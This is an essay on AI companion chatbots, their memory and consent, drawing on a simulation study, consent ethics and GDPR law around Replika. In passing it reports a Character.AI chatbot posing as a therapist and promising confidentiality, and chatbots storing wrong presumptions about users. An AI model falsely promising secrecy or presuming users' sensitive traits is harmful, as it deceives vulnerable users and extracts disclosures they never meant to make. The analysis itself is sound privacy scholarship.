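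A further test showed that the effect compounds over time. From session 41 to session 50, another model edited the chatbot's replies to remove every mention of a randomly chosen group of attributes. Users then gave 37 first-time exact disclosures per 1,000 attributes in that group, compared with 58 per 1,000 among the attributes left alone. If each mention affected only the user's next message, the edits should have prevented about 9 disclosures per 1,000 attributes, but they prevented 21. This is probably because a detail the user doesn't give never enters the record, so the chatbot has less to bring up in later sessions.

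### Correcting, refusing and staying silent

A user who notices the chatbot presuming something can correct it, refuse to discuss it or let it pass. In the simulation, none of these responses reliably kept the information out of the record.

Correcting a false statement usually means giving the true one. If the chatbot refers to Ruth as married and she replies that she and Tom never married, the record now contains her real marital status.

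A chatbot's mistakes about a user often persist when the user doesn't correct them. Only 3% of responses carried forward a wrong detail about the user from an earlier session, but users neither corrected nor refused 68% of those details. The next summary recorded 65% of the uncorrected errors, and the model repeated 46% of them the next time it guessed the user's attributes. Staying silent doesn't protect users when the chatbot is right either, because the summary can store its remark as a fact about them.

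Refusing to discuss a topic can also reveal information. Kaneko and colleagues studied this in runs where they told simulated users not to state any attribute and blocked messages that did. Users with something sensitive to hide declined to discuss it more often, and the model's next guesses shifted accordingly.

| User's true situation | Refused to discuss it | Correct guesses without a refusal | Correct guesses after a refusal |
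|---|---|---|---|
| No health insurance | 21% | 27% | 41% |
| Has health insurance | 7% | 90% | 71% |
| Not a citizen | 24% | 23% | 39% |
| Citizen | 5% | 94% | 80% |
| Has a disability | 18% | 29% | 38% |
| No disability | 6% | 86% | 74% |

For health insurance, correct guesses rose by 14 points among the uninsured and fell by 19 among the insured, a combined shift of 33 points towards "not covered". The combined shifts were 30 points for citizenship and 21 for disability. A refusal therefore tended to expose people who had the sensitive attribute and cast suspicion on those who did not.

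This result is the least secure. The simulated users chose when to refuse, so something else in those conversations may have influenced the guesses. Claude's judgments about what to hide may also differ from a person's. And because "undetermined" counts as wrong, part of the drop in accuracy for insured users could come from the model answering "undetermined" more often, rather than guessing that they were uninsured.

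The simulation also left out lying. The simulated users were instructed never to contradict their attributes, whereas some of the people Chiu and Foote interviewed routinely gave false names. A user who lives in Cardiff but answers "yes, in Leeds" puts a false city in the record instead of the real one. But the chatbot then gives advice for the wrong city, and few people could keep up two dozen such lies over 80 conversations.

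### Telling the chatbot not to bring it up

Kaneko and colleagues found a simple remedy, a short instruction telling the chatbot not to state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm any of the 24 attributes unless the user raised it in the current conversation. The chatbot could still use what the user had previously asked for, tried or preferred. They compared this with software that anonymised either the user's messages or the stored summaries. The results below are averages for the two downloadable models. Claude Sonnet 5 scored quality from 1 to 5.

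| Version | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence with earlier sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory with the instruction | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Memory with anonymised messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Memory with anonymised summaries | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The instruction removed essentially all the extra leakage and reduced coherence only slightly. Anonymising reduced leakage further but made the memory much less useful. The instruction also worked when the software stored updatable facts or searched for relevant summaries, instead of giving the chatbot the whole history. It was less dependable when a stronger model, Kimi K3, examined Qwen's records. Leakage was then 58% with the instruction, 62% with ordinary memory and 53% with no memory.

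The remedy stops memory from adding to the leakage, but it doesn't reduce the other 53%. It may also sacrifice little usefulness only because the attributes were demographic. A chatbot can help someone plan a budget or write a complaint without mentioning their age or race. Ruth, however, wants her companion to remember her miscarriage so that it will ask her about it. An instruction never to raise her health first would prevent the prompting, but it would also take away the questions she values. CareCall's users also often liked being asked.

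### From simulated users to people

The main experiment used simulated users, so no person confided anything. These users wanted help with practical requests, and the researchers measured the kind of facts that appear on a census form. Some of these, such as disability and health insurance, are close to intimate, but guessing that someone has a disability is still far from learning about a suicide attempt. People may guard a secret like that more closely than their occupation, or they may share it after one kind question. The simulation doesn't show which is more likely.

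Kaneko and colleagues ran a small pilot with eight people, who each had 30 sessions with a chatbot about matters in their own lives. Memory switched on or off every five sessions, and the participants didn't know when. The researchers tracked eight of the original attributes, including age, income and marital status, and asked participants not to state any of them directly.

For all eight people, the model made more of its first correct guesses in sessions with memory on than off, with totals of 31 and 7. Seven participants had at least one correctly guessed attribute that they didn't remember stating. The chatbot also made 214 mentions with memory on and 54 with it off, and people left 80% of them uncorrected. They confirmed 11%, despite the instruction, while a comparable set of simulated users confirmed 2%.

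If memory made no difference, the chance of all eight people leaning the same way would be 1 in 256, so the direction of the effect is probably real. Eight people are far too few to establish its size, and the pilot did not cover intimate subjects. Still, the pilot makes it harder to dismiss the loop as a quirk of one language model talking to another.

### Consenting to a record that prompts its own growth

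When a chatbot uses its record of what a user has said to shape its replies, those replies can prompt the user to disclose more. A company's claim that the record contains only what users were willing to share is then incomplete. Suppose Ruth mentions that she can't face the office. A week later, her chatbot suggests something to do "while you're off work", and she replies that her sick leave runs until March. She typed this herself, but she never set out to tell the company when her leave ends. Whether a prompted answer like this is voluntary is a separate question, and it is harder to answer when the person is in distress.

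When Ruth turned memory on, she could reasonably have understood that the companion would keep what she told it. She is less likely to have understood that it would use those details in ways that led her to disclose more, so her consent to storage doesn't obviously cover that use.

The case that Ruth consented is even weaker for some entries, because she never supplied them. The summaries in the simulation were supposed to contain only what the user had said, but in the ordinary memory runs, roughly a tenth of the details recorded about users' attributes came solely from chatbot remarks that the user hadn't contradicted. If Ruth's companion wrongly assumes that she has stopped taking antidepressants, and she is too tired to correct it, the company may store a false statement about her health that she neither made nor approved.

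The company can also prevent this much more easily than Ruth can. It can add a paragraph to the chatbot's instructions, whereas she would have to notice each presumption, often in the middle of a conversation about something else. Her only simple alternative is to switch memory off, which would make the companion less useful.

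## Can someone who confides in distress give meaningful consent?

Distress alone doesn't stop Ruth from consenting. Even at two in the morning, she could give valid consent for her AI companion to remember the miscarriage, and people in worse states than hers make valid decisions about surgery. But she probably made no decision about most of what the company might do with her words. She was confiding in the companion, and the company's only evidence of permission is that she accepted its terms months earlier.

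### What valid consent requires

Philosophers worked out the conditions of consent mainly for medicine. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, define informed consent as an autonomous authorisation. A patient gives it when she intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free from other people's control. They say "substantial" because they reject the view that true informed consent is never possible.

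Authorising someone to act is more than going along with them. Faden and Beauchamp give the example of a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal. The child complies but hasn't given the principal permission. A person who authorises an act uses her own right to give someone else the right to act, and she takes on some responsibility for the result. She has consented in Faden and Beauchamp's sense only if she understands that she is doing this and intends to.

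According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent also covers a particular act under a particular description. For example, a man may consent to a doctor touching his testicles as part of a cancer exam. People can normally withdraw their consent, and there may be parts of that power that nobody can waive, such as the right to leave a clinical trial.

Capacity, which Faden and Beauchamp call competence, is the ability to perform a particular task, here making a decision. A patient may be able to decide about a simple, low-risk procedure but not a complicated one, and may lack the ability one week and have it the next.

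Authorising something is different from giving legally valid consent. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a nineteen-year-old who, after careful thought, gives a kidney to her injured twin in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. Conversely, under a North Carolina statute they cite, a signed form counts as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient didn't. Ruth's acceptance of the terms, if it has legal effect at all, could be like that signature.

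Faden and Beauchamp confined their account to medicine and research, so applying it to a chatbot stretches it, though this seems fair for intimate disclosures. The Stanford entry concludes that people generally need to give fuller consent when an intervention is risky or affects a more private part of the body, and when the practitioner has conflicting interests and little supervision. A company that can profit from a record of someone's miscarriage has an obvious conflict of interest.

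### When did Ruth consent?

Ruth might have consented at either of two moments, and neither satisfies all the conditions.

| Condition | When she signed up | When she told the companion |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising | She accepted the terms | She told a secret, which is a different act |
| Understanding | She had probably not read the terms | She knew what she was revealing, but was hardly thinking about the company |
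| Voluntariness | She could have picked another app or none | Nobody pressed her, though she had few other people to tell |
| Capacity | No reason for doubt | Perhaps reduced |
| Definite object | She had nothing to confide yet | The secret was definite, but the uses were not |
| Power to withdraw | Leaving would have cost her nothing | Leaving would cost her a companion that knows her |

The company's best answer is that Ruth gave a general permission when she signed up, which covered what she disclosed later. People do give permissions of this kind. Since 2018, US federal regulations have let people who donate blood in a medical trial authorise its use in any future trial, without a new request each time. Faden and Beauchamp even accept that a patient could autonomously hand every medical decision to her doctor.

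But bioethicists usually disapprove of blanket consent, as the Stanford entry notes, and a blood donor at least knows what she is donating when she signs. Ruth agreed to the terms before the pregnancy, the loss and the return of her depression. Her general permission might reasonably cover an app remembering what people usually tell apps, but it is a weak basis for anything the company does with what she disclosed in the worst week of her year.

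### Telling a confidant is not authorising a company

The simplest argument against consent is that Ruth never authorised anything. She meant to tell the companion something, and the company received it because the companion is the company's software.

Chiu and Foote found that the people they interviewed often trusted the companion while doubting the business behind it. One thought Replika safer than a human friend because there was "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". Chiu and Foote call this "simulated co-ownership". Friends who share a secret look after it together and can renegotiate who else may know it, whereas a chatbot only appears to take on that role.

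People in clinical trials often overestimate what they will gain because they believe the trial exists to treat them, when its purpose is to produce knowledge. Bioethicists call this the therapeutic misconception. Someone who expects a friend's discretion from a commercial product is making much the same mistake.

The argument doesn't apply equally to everyone. Another of Chiu and Foote's interviewees described the information as shared with both Replika and the company. A user who knows this and asks the companion to remember something has authorised the company to store it, because the companion can't remember it otherwise. So the argument doesn't rule out consent to recall, at least for users who understand the arrangement. It still rules out consent to training, advertising or sale when the only evidence of permission is that the user told the secret.

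A chatbot's promise of secrecy, like the one made by a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist, further undermines consent. Bioethicists broadly agree that lying about relevant matters violates the requirement of informed consent. The Stanford entry extends this to deception that a doctor did not intend but could foresee, such as when the doctor uses obscure Latin only to impress. A company that knows its characters promise confidentiality is in a similar position to that doctor.

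### Uses that nobody can foresee

Ruth could instead rely on the privacy policy to learn what she was permitting, but the evidence collected in *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) suggests that people often misunderstand such policies and overestimate the protection they offer. In a 2014 Pew survey, 52% of respondents wrongly believed that a privacy policy ensures that the company keeps everything it collects confidential. A 2009 study led by Joseph Turow found that most people thought a website with a privacy policy couldn't share their data without permission.

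Reading the policy doesn't reliably help people understand it. In research by Kirsten Martin, people who had just read a privacy notice still believed that it protected their data more than it did. Omri Ben-Shahar's team found that simplifying notices had essentially no effect on people's comprehension or willingness to disclose. This research predates chatbots with persistent memory, so the percentages may have changed, but it gives little reason to expect that a shorter policy would have helped Ruth understand.

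The terms can also change after a person in distress accepts them. A 2022 review of 122 leading websites found that every one reserved the right to change its terms unilaterally. Solove compares agreeing to such terms to signing a blank cheque.

Inferences are even harder to anticipate. Companies analyse data to find what isn't obvious, and what an algorithm concludes about one person depends partly on other people's data. Ruth could know every word in her record and still not be able to predict what the company might infer from it. Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, admits that he can't confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell.

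This argument concerns two conditions for consent: that the person understands what she is agreeing to, and that what she is agreeing to is definite. The best reply is that patients don't fully understand surgery either, yet nobody concludes that surgeons are assaulting them. Some philosophers hold that a fair and honest opportunity to understand is enough, even if the person doesn't take it. Others think consent can be valid when someone knows she understands poorly and goes ahead anyway. Many people who confide in chatbots without trusting their confidentiality may be doing that.

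The reply works for uses that the company described plainly. Even then, a doctor who learns that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk should make some effort to explain it again, and companies have had years of research showing that users misunderstand. The reply fails for uses that the company invented later or kept vague. Ruth can knowingly take a gamble, but someone has to tell her roughly what she might lose. Unforeseeability therefore invalidates consent to undisclosed uses and only weakens consent to the rest.

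### What distress does to a decision

Faden and Beauchamp treat capacity as a matter of degree. They suggest that an experienced surgeon is likely to be more competent to consent to an operation than a frightened young soldier. A person with manic depression might be unable to consent to treatment during an acute manic phase but able to at other times. Hospitals still have to set a threshold for capacity, and the soldier may well meet it even though fear makes his decision worse.

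We mostly have to infer how much a night like Ruth's affects a decision about data. Solove reviews research on people in ordinary circumstances, who tend to favour immediate benefits over later harms and to underestimate the chance that something will go wrong. He gives the example of a shopper who accepts tracking in return for a 10% discount. Ruth gets a kind reply when she can't sleep, which is a much greater benefit than a discount, and the possible harm is just as distant and vague. It would be surprising if distress made her better at weighing the two, but this is an extrapolation from calm shoppers to a grieving woman.

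Some evidence also suggests that people talking about painful subjects can take memory into account. In an experiment by Cox and colleagues, participants who began by discussing loneliness preferred the chatbot that said it would forget them. They were not in crisis, so the result shows only that discussing a sad subject doesn't make people indifferent to what happens to their words.

Distress does not undermine a refusal in the same way as it undermines a permission. The Stanford entry observes that a "no" to a medical intervention often counts even when the patient lacks the capacity or information to give an autonomous "yes". Similarly, the company has good reason to obey if Ruth types "forget I said that" at two in the morning, but to check with her later if she types "remember everything about me for ever".

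In most cases, then, distress weakens consent but doesn't invalidate it. The exceptions are states such as acute mania, in which a person may be unable to make the decision. The capacity needed for valid consent can also vary with what someone is consenting to. Ruth needs very little capacity to consent to a one-line note about her miscarriage, and considerably more to license her conversations to strangers.

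### When deletion means losing the companion

A person's consent is weaker if she would lose too much by refusing or by changing her mind later. Chiu and Foote's interviewees saw their past conversations as the foundation of the relationship, and they disclosed vulnerable things partly to get better support. If Ruth deletes the record, she loses some of what made the companion worth talking to.

Nobody is coercing her in the sense most philosophers use. Coercion roughly requires a threat to leave her, if she refuses, far below her present position or the one she is entitled to. Her situation is closer to what the Stanford entry calls a "no choice" situation, such as that of a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Some philosophers think his consent is involuntary because his alternatives are so bad. But a rich patient who must choose between an unpleasant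 drug and death also has no decent alternative, and her doctor may clearly treat her if she consents. Miller and Wertheimer, whose work the entry discusses, conclude that consent is insufficiently voluntary only when the offer itself unfairly reduces a person's options.

That test distinguishes losses that deletion inevitably involves from losses the company creates. A companion can't remember what it no longer has a record of, so the company hasn't taken anything from Ruth when deletion removes its memory. But if the app provides memory only to users who also allow training, or makes Ruth erase the whole companion to remove one night, the company has created the loss, and her agreement to the additional use is not properly voluntary.

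If the investigators in the entry's drug example offered the drug free to everyone, whether or not they joined the trial, those who joined would be choosing more freely. A company could likewise offer memory to people who refuse to let their conversations be used for training.

Some of the pressure to stay would remain even without unfair bundling, because the attachment grows with the record and makes leaving harder. This weakens consent to long retention, since Ruth's silence over three years may show only that she dreads starting again.

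### Tom never agreed

However well Ruth meets the conditions, she can authorise only what is hers to authorise. Faden and Beauchamp describe consent as a person using whatever right, power or control she has to give another a right to act. Ruth has no such right over Tom's privacy, so the company has no consent to use information about him, regardless of her distress.

Ruth didn't necessarily wrong Tom by talking about him. People regularly discuss their partners with friends and therapists, and they often need to. A rule requiring Tom's permission would prevent Ruth from getting advice about her own relationship, and it would be dangerous for someone whose partner was violent. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees had shared what was happening in the lives of family and friends. Another avoided saying anything about people that would upset them if said to their faces. Both seem like ordinary,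 decent behaviour.

If Ruth tells a friend that Tom goes quiet, the friend might remember it, but a company can store the remark, search for it and combine it with others. Removing Tom's name wouldn't entirely solve this, since the miscarriage was his loss as well as Ruth's and anyone who knows the couple would recognise him. This doesn't invalidate Ruth's consent to the use of her own information, but the company needs some other justification for what it does with Tom's.

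### The case for taking Ruth at her word

Much of the case against consent can sound condescending, because people can be vulnerable and still capable of making their own decisions. Most adults who are grieving or depressed continue to manage their money, raise children and choose their doctors. Patients consent to operations while frightened and in pain. If illness invalidated consent, the people who most needed treatment would be least able to obtain it.

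The medical comparison is a good reason to accept Ruth's consent to being remembered, but a weaker reason to accept her consent to other uses. An operation is supposed to help the patient who agrees to it. Rules for medical research are usually stricter than rules for equally intrusive treatment, and the standard explanation is that research serves general knowledge instead of the individual. The Stanford entry points out that the distinction is less clear than this, since some doctors mainly want money and some trials are safer than ordinary care. Still, a companion that uses the miscarriage to comfort Ruth is doing something like treatment, while a company that trains a model on it is doing something closer to research.

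Hospital patients also rely on more than a consent form. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that patients seldom understand the details of what they sign, and go ahead because they trust the doctors' long training, the certification boards, the professional codes and the oversight by other doctors. Online, users have only the agreement to rely on. Ill people can consent to surgery partly because these other safeguards protect them if they have misunderstood the form.

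The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. Solove thinks most privacy consent is fictitious, but he accepts that autonomy requires some freedom to make poor or badly informed choices, and that some people gladly exchange their data for free services. Many users of AI companions, including several Chiu and Foote interviewed, want a record. A regulator who banned memory for distressed users would be taking away, for their own good, something they value.

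Such a ban would also defeat its purpose. To decide whether Ruth was too upset to consent, the company would have to assess her mental health from her messages, which she may not want it to do.

But protecting Ruth from the company's other plans needn't override any choice of hers. If a law forbids the company from selling her conversation, she can still confide, and the companion can still ask how she is the next evening. The objection applies only to people who want the additional use. One interviewee worried about past security breaches but was willing to let companies use their information to make improvements. A complete ban on training would override that person's choice. They ought to have some way to agree, preferably at a calmer time of day.

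### Repairing consent

The most familiar response to bad consent is to improve how companies ask for it. They can write shorter policies, require users to opt in, and ask when users have time to think.

Nissenbaum doubts that better notices can solve the problem, because of what she calls the transparency paradox. A policy that describes every use and recipient is too long for people to read or understand, while a short one leaves out the details that matter. Asking separately about each use also causes problems. Solove cites a study in which people given more privacy options felt more regret and were less satisfied with their choices.

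Faden and Beauchamp offer a sensible way to compare imperfect consent rules. Other things being equal, one set is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorisations, blocks fewer of them, and allows fewer agreements that aren't autonomous. By that measure, waiting until the next afternoon to show Ruth the note about her miscarriage and ask whether to keep it would be better than relying on the terms she accepted at sign-up, because she would be calmer and could see exactly what she was deciding about.

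That works for one note and one purpose, but it wouldn't help her judge a sale five years away, and it wouldn't help Tom at all. Someone who confides every night would get a question every day and soon tap "keep" without reading. Better consent is worth having for small, concrete decisions, but it can't cover everything a company might do with a record.

### Judging where the information goes

Nissenbaum's alternative, contextual integrity, starts from the setting in which someone shared the information. Every setting has norms about who may share what information, about whom, with whom and under what conditions. Patients expect a doctor to keep their details confidential but accept that the doctor may consult a specialist. They would be shocked if the doctor sold the same details to a marketing company, because selling them violates the norms of medicine.

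The theory gives plausible answers in Ruth's case without requiring anyone to establish her state of mind. A companion that asks how she is the next evening is behaving as a confidant should, while a company that tells an advertiser about the miscarriage is not. The theory also handles Tom's case better than consent does, because people may talk to a confidant about their partners on the understanding that the confidant won't repeat it.

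New technology often has no settled norms. In such cases, Nissenbaum looks for an older setting that resembles it, and treats departures from the older setting's norms as suspect unless they serve that setting's purposes or wider moral values. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), objects that the parties to a lawsuit would disagree about which setting applies. Supporters of Nissenbaum's theory have compared a search engine to a public library, but Google could say that its users are consumers. Diamantis expects companies to win more of these disputes over time, since they have more money and appear in court more often. A practice that survives a challenge can then become normal, and so join the norms that judges apply in the next case.

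Companion apps are an unusually good test of this objection. Ruth would compare hers to a close friend, while its maker might compare it to a video game. That comparison would be awkward if the maker had advertised the app as a friend, and a court could reasonably hold the company to the relationship it sold. Chesterman similarly suggests that privacy law should consider the kind of relationship a system simulates as well as the data it collects. This works less well for general assistants, which help people with both spreadsheets and divorces without promising friendship. Since more people confide in general assistants than in companion apps, Diamantis's objection remains serious in many cases.

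### Duties that don't depend on agreement

Suppose Ruth had told a therapist instead. She would have been just as upset, might have signed the paperwork without reading it, and would still have complained about Tom. The therapist would probably have taken notes. But her state of mind that day would matter much less, because any therapist would owe her confidentiality without her having to negotiate for it.

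The law supports this in medicine. On the TeachPrivacy blog, Solove describes patients who successfully sued doctors for revealing confidential information. Courts have compared doctors to fiduciaries, such as trustees, who must act in the interests of people who depend on them. In a 1965 Ohio case, the court held an insurance company liable for inducing a doctor to break a patient's confidence. Ruth's consent would still matter with a therapist, but mostly for departures from the normal arrangement, such as publishing her case.

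Balkin (2020), in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, argues that the law should treat digital companies that collect and use people's data as "information fiduciaries" because users depend on these companies and are vulnerable to them. The companies would owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty whatever the users had agreed to. This model is attractive for someone confiding in distress because the dependence and vulnerability that weaken her consent also give rise to the companies' duties.

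The best-known critics are Khan and Pozen (2019), whose *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* takes Facebook as its main case. One of their objections is that directors would have divided loyalties. They already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders, particularly when advertisers provide the revenue. According to *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, critics also regard the model as incompatible with the corporate law of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered. A partial answer is that directors must already obey many laws that cost shareholders money, and a duty to users would be one more. Subscriptions also reduce the conflict over advertising, though a subscription company still profits when lonely people stay attached.

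In *Symposium*, their summary of the essay, Khan and Pozen also argue that Facebook is unlike a doctor. A doctor needs sensitive information to do the job, whereas Facebook simply requires personal data in exchange for access to a network. This objection is much weaker against a companion app. Ruth's companion can't respond to her grief without knowing about it, and its replies are tailored to her. But it lacks a therapist's training, and calling its maker a fiduciary might give the product undeserved professional standing.

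They also argue that the fiduciary model doesn't escape the problem of consent. In a traditional fiduciary relationship, the client understands and approves the main terms, but surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know it classified their interests and traits. The comparison with therapists partly answers this objection. A therapist's duty of confidentiality protects patients whether or not they understand the terms, and it would be perverse to withhold that duty from the people who understand least.

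Their broadest worry is that a duty of loyalty could distract lawmakers from what they see as the real sources of harm, Facebook's business model and market dominance. A company that holds the confidences of hundreds of millions of people would still have enormous power even if it behaved loyally. That is a reason to pass other laws as well, and perhaps to be suspicious when a large company volunteers to be a fiduciary, but it doesn't show that Ruth would be better off without the duty.

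Solove responds that Khan and Pozen took the idea too literally, and that lawmakers can adapt principles from fiduciary law to data without treating every website as a doctor. But someone then has to define what loyalty requires, and Richards and Hartzog acknowledge in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) that nobody can judge the proposal without that definition. Their version would prohibit companies from designing tools or processing data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Using Ruth's miscarriage to sell her something while she is grieving would clearly break that rule. It is less clear whether training a model on her conversation would break it, since the training might neither harm nor help her.

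Solove's *Murky Consent* combines these duties with a reduced role for consent. A user's agreement would give the company only a weak and limited licence, which regulators could always challenge. The company would have to obtain agreement appropriately, act loyally, and avoid thwarting reasonable expectations or creating unreasonable risks. Ruth's agreement could then let the companion remember her loss and ask about it, but accepting the terms wouldn't let the company sell the conversation.

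This seems the most promising of the approaches for people in distress, because it respects what Ruth wanted without assuming that she approved everything else. Its weakness is that it relies on reasonable expectations, which can fall as people get used to bad treatment. If enough companies sell intimate conversations, users may come to expect it. A therapist's duty doesn't weaken in this way, since a patient who expects her therapist to gossip still has a right to confidentiality.

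## When does European law treat a disclosure as consent?

Under the GDPR, telling a chatbot a secret almost never counts as consent to what the company behind it later does with that information. The company can usually rely on another legal basis to process ordinary personal data. For health data, such as Ruth's miscarriage, it normally needs her explicit consent, which she doesn't give just by telling the chatbot what happened.

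### The definition and its conditions

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication that a person agrees to the use of their data. The person must give it through a statement or a clear affirmative action.

Article 7 adds conditions. The company must be able to prove that Ruth consented. If it asks for consent within a longer document, such as terms of service, the request must stand out from the rest. She can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as she gave it, and the company must tell her so before she consents. In judging whether she consented freely, a court must give great weight to whether the company made the service conditional on consent to a use of data that the service doesn't need. Neither article mentions distress, so a court would have to consider Ruth's state of mind when deciding whether her consent was "freely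 given" and "informed".

The main commentary is the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). The Board brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, and its guidelines steer them but do not bind the courts. According to National Law Review's *EDPB publishes updated guidelines consent under GDPR*, the 2020 guidelines slightly update a 2018 version by the Board's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party. The Working Party was strict about consent because a company asks for it when it wants to do something that would otherwise be unlawful.

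According to i-SCOOP, a business website, consent can fail to be free when there is an imbalance of power, when conditions are attached to the service, when one request bundles several purposes, or when people who refuse are put at a disadvantage. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, addressed most of these problems in its Meta ruling of July 2023 (case C-252/21). Meta had been linking Facebook accounts to records of what the same people did on other websites and apps. The Court held that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, although its dominance makes that harder to show. Users must be able to refuse each use of their data that the service doesn't need, separately and without giving up the service, but the company may, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for a version without those uses. If Ruth's app offered memory only to people who also accepted training, her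 consent to training would probably fail this test.

### Why health data needs two permissions

Using health data requires both a legal basis under Article 6 and one of the ten exceptions to the ban in Article 9. "Necessary for a contract" and "legitimate interest" appear in Article 6 but not in Article 9. A company might therefore justify storing Ruth's taste in films under its contract with her, but the contract alone can't justify storing a record of her miscarriage.

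Most of the exceptions in Article 9 fit a companion app badly, which leaves explicit consent. The exception for health care depends on a duty of professional secrecy, which the app's maker doesn't have. Another covers data that a person has "manifestly made public", which excludes a private chat. The exception for vital interests applies only when someone is physically or legally incapable of consenting, so it might cover a user who has lost consciousness after an overdose, but not Ruth.

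An example in the EDPB's guidelines shows how the two articles combine. A company makes custom ski goggles using prescriptions that customers send with their orders. The EDPB concludes that the company needs explicit consent to use the prescriptions because they are health data, even though it can't fulfil the contract without them. The EDPB considers this consent freely given because customers who don't want to share their prescriptions can buy standard goggles.

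Other people's health information is a harder problem, because Ruth can't consent for a sister with bipolar disorder any more than she can for Tom. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, which protects Ruth when she talks about her sister but doesn't protect the company. Replika's privacy policy in early 2023 had a section on "People mentioned in the chat", so its maker knew it was handling data about them. A strict reading of Article 9 would stop a chatbot from advising someone whose mother has dementia. Hardly anyone would want that result, but the GDPR offers no simple way to avoid it.

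### Is spontaneous sharing explicit consent?

In March 2023 Luka, the American company that makes Replika, told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that it did not collect special category data. It argued that users share such data spontaneously, and that their sharing "must therefore be qualified as covered by explicit consent". The Garante's decision on Replika, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), records this argument.

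The two halves of the argument contradict each other, since a company that collected no sensitive data would not need consent to use it. But the second half has some appeal. Nobody made Ruth mention the miscarriage. She knew the software had to read her message to answer it, and a consent form at two in the morning would have been unkind and useless. The argument still has to meet the legal conditions for consent, and it does badly on each.

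Consent is explicit only if the person expressly states it. *Article 29 Working Party publishes guidance on consent under the GDPR*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, gives examples such as filling in an electronic form, sending an email or using an electronic signature. A user who writes "I lost the baby last week" explicitly discloses a miscarriage but doesn't express agreement to anything.

Ruth's message might not even amount to ordinary consent. The EDPB says that scrolling down a webpage can't signal agreement, partly because scrolling is hard to distinguish from everything else people do on the page. Typing to a companion is likewise just part of using it. Luka's reading would also make Article 9 much weaker, since the ban would no longer apply whenever people supplied their own sensitive data. The goggle company, for example, would have had explicit consent as soon as a customer sent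 in a prescription.

Article 9(2)(a) requires consent for "one or more specified purposes", and Ruth's sentence specifies none. At most it implies that she wants an answer. Luka also used snippets of conversation to improve its model, and the privacy policy in force in February 2023 didn't distinguish that purpose from running the chat. A user could hardly have agreed to that use by talking about a diagnosis.

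**Prior information.** Before agreeing, a person must know at least who the controller is and what it wants the data for. Someone who believes she is confiding in a character may not be thinking of the company. Replika's privacy policy was available only in English, so many of its Italian users may not have been able to read it.

If disclosing a secret counts as consent, it is hard to say what would count as withdrawing that consent. A company that took Luka's argument seriously would have to treat "forget I said that" as a withdrawal and act on it. Luka told the Garante that users could request erasure and that Luka evaluated these requests case by case. Withdrawing consent requires no such evaluation, because the person doesn't have to give a reason.

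Luka would also have had trouble proving consent. According to *Consent*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, the guidelines suggest keeping evidence such as information about the session in which the person agreed and documentation of how the company asked. Ruth's chat log would show only that she talked about her miscarriage.

The argument should therefore fail, but the Garante never ruled on it. Its emergency order of February 2023 listed Article 9 among the possible infringements, but the formal charges a year later did not include it.

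A more modest version of Luka's position could work. When Ruth set up the app, it could have asked for her consent to use anything she said about her health to reply to her and to remember it for later conversations. If she had ticked a box to agree, her explicit consent would have covered what she later said about the miscarriage. The law is more permissive here than many bioethicists, since it accepts consent to a category of data before the person knows what she will have to tell. However, according to Cooley's *GDPR guidance on consent requirements*, the guidelines recommend refreshing consent at appropriate intervals, with full information each time. For a companion app, reasonable times would include the anniversary of signing up and the afternoon after a night like Ruth's.

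### Facts that Ruth never stated

Under an August 2022 ruling by the Court of Justice (case C-184/20), Article 9 can cover sensitive facts that can be inferred from what users say, as well as those they state outright. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and the state ethics commission published the declarations online. Some included the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing such a name was a use of special category data, because a reader could work out the declarant's sexual orientation from it by comparison or deduction.

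In the Meta ruling, the Court went further and said the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct or the company was looking for it. The note "User has depression" is therefore health data even if Ruth was only afraid that her depression had come back. A company also can't defend itself by saying its software picked up the fact by accident.

Under another passage in the ruling, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when it collects them, the ban covers the whole set unless an exception applies. Ruth's transcripts mix recipes and work emails with messages about the miscarriage. Taken literally, the passage would bring the entire conversation under Article 9 because of one sentence about her health.

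It is unclear how weak an inference can be and still bring data under Article 9. In October 2024 the Court treated orders for medicines from an online pharmacy as health data, although some customers might have been buying for someone else. But nearly any long record supports some inference of this kind. Messages sent at two in the morning, for example, suggest insomnia or a night shift. If every such possibility triggered Article 9, little personal data would fall outside it. A written note that a user is depressed clearly falls under the article, but it is uncertain whether a timestamp that nobody has analysed does.

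### Contract and legitimate interest

Explicit consent satisfies Article 9, but the company also needs a legal basis under Article 6. It could use the same consent for both, but companies often prefer a basis that users can't withdraw. Luka told the Garante that it processed data to run conversations on the basis of its contract with users, and to develop its model on the basis of legitimate interest.

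A company can rely on a contract to justify using personal data only if the contract requires that use. In the Meta ruling, the Court said that it isn't enough for the use to be helpful. It must be objectively indispensable to a purpose integral to the service, so that the company couldn't deliver the main thing it had promised without using the data. Meta argued that it needed the data to personalise what people saw on Facebook, but the Court doubted this because Meta could offer an equivalent service without such personalisation.

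Legitimate interest involves a three-step test:

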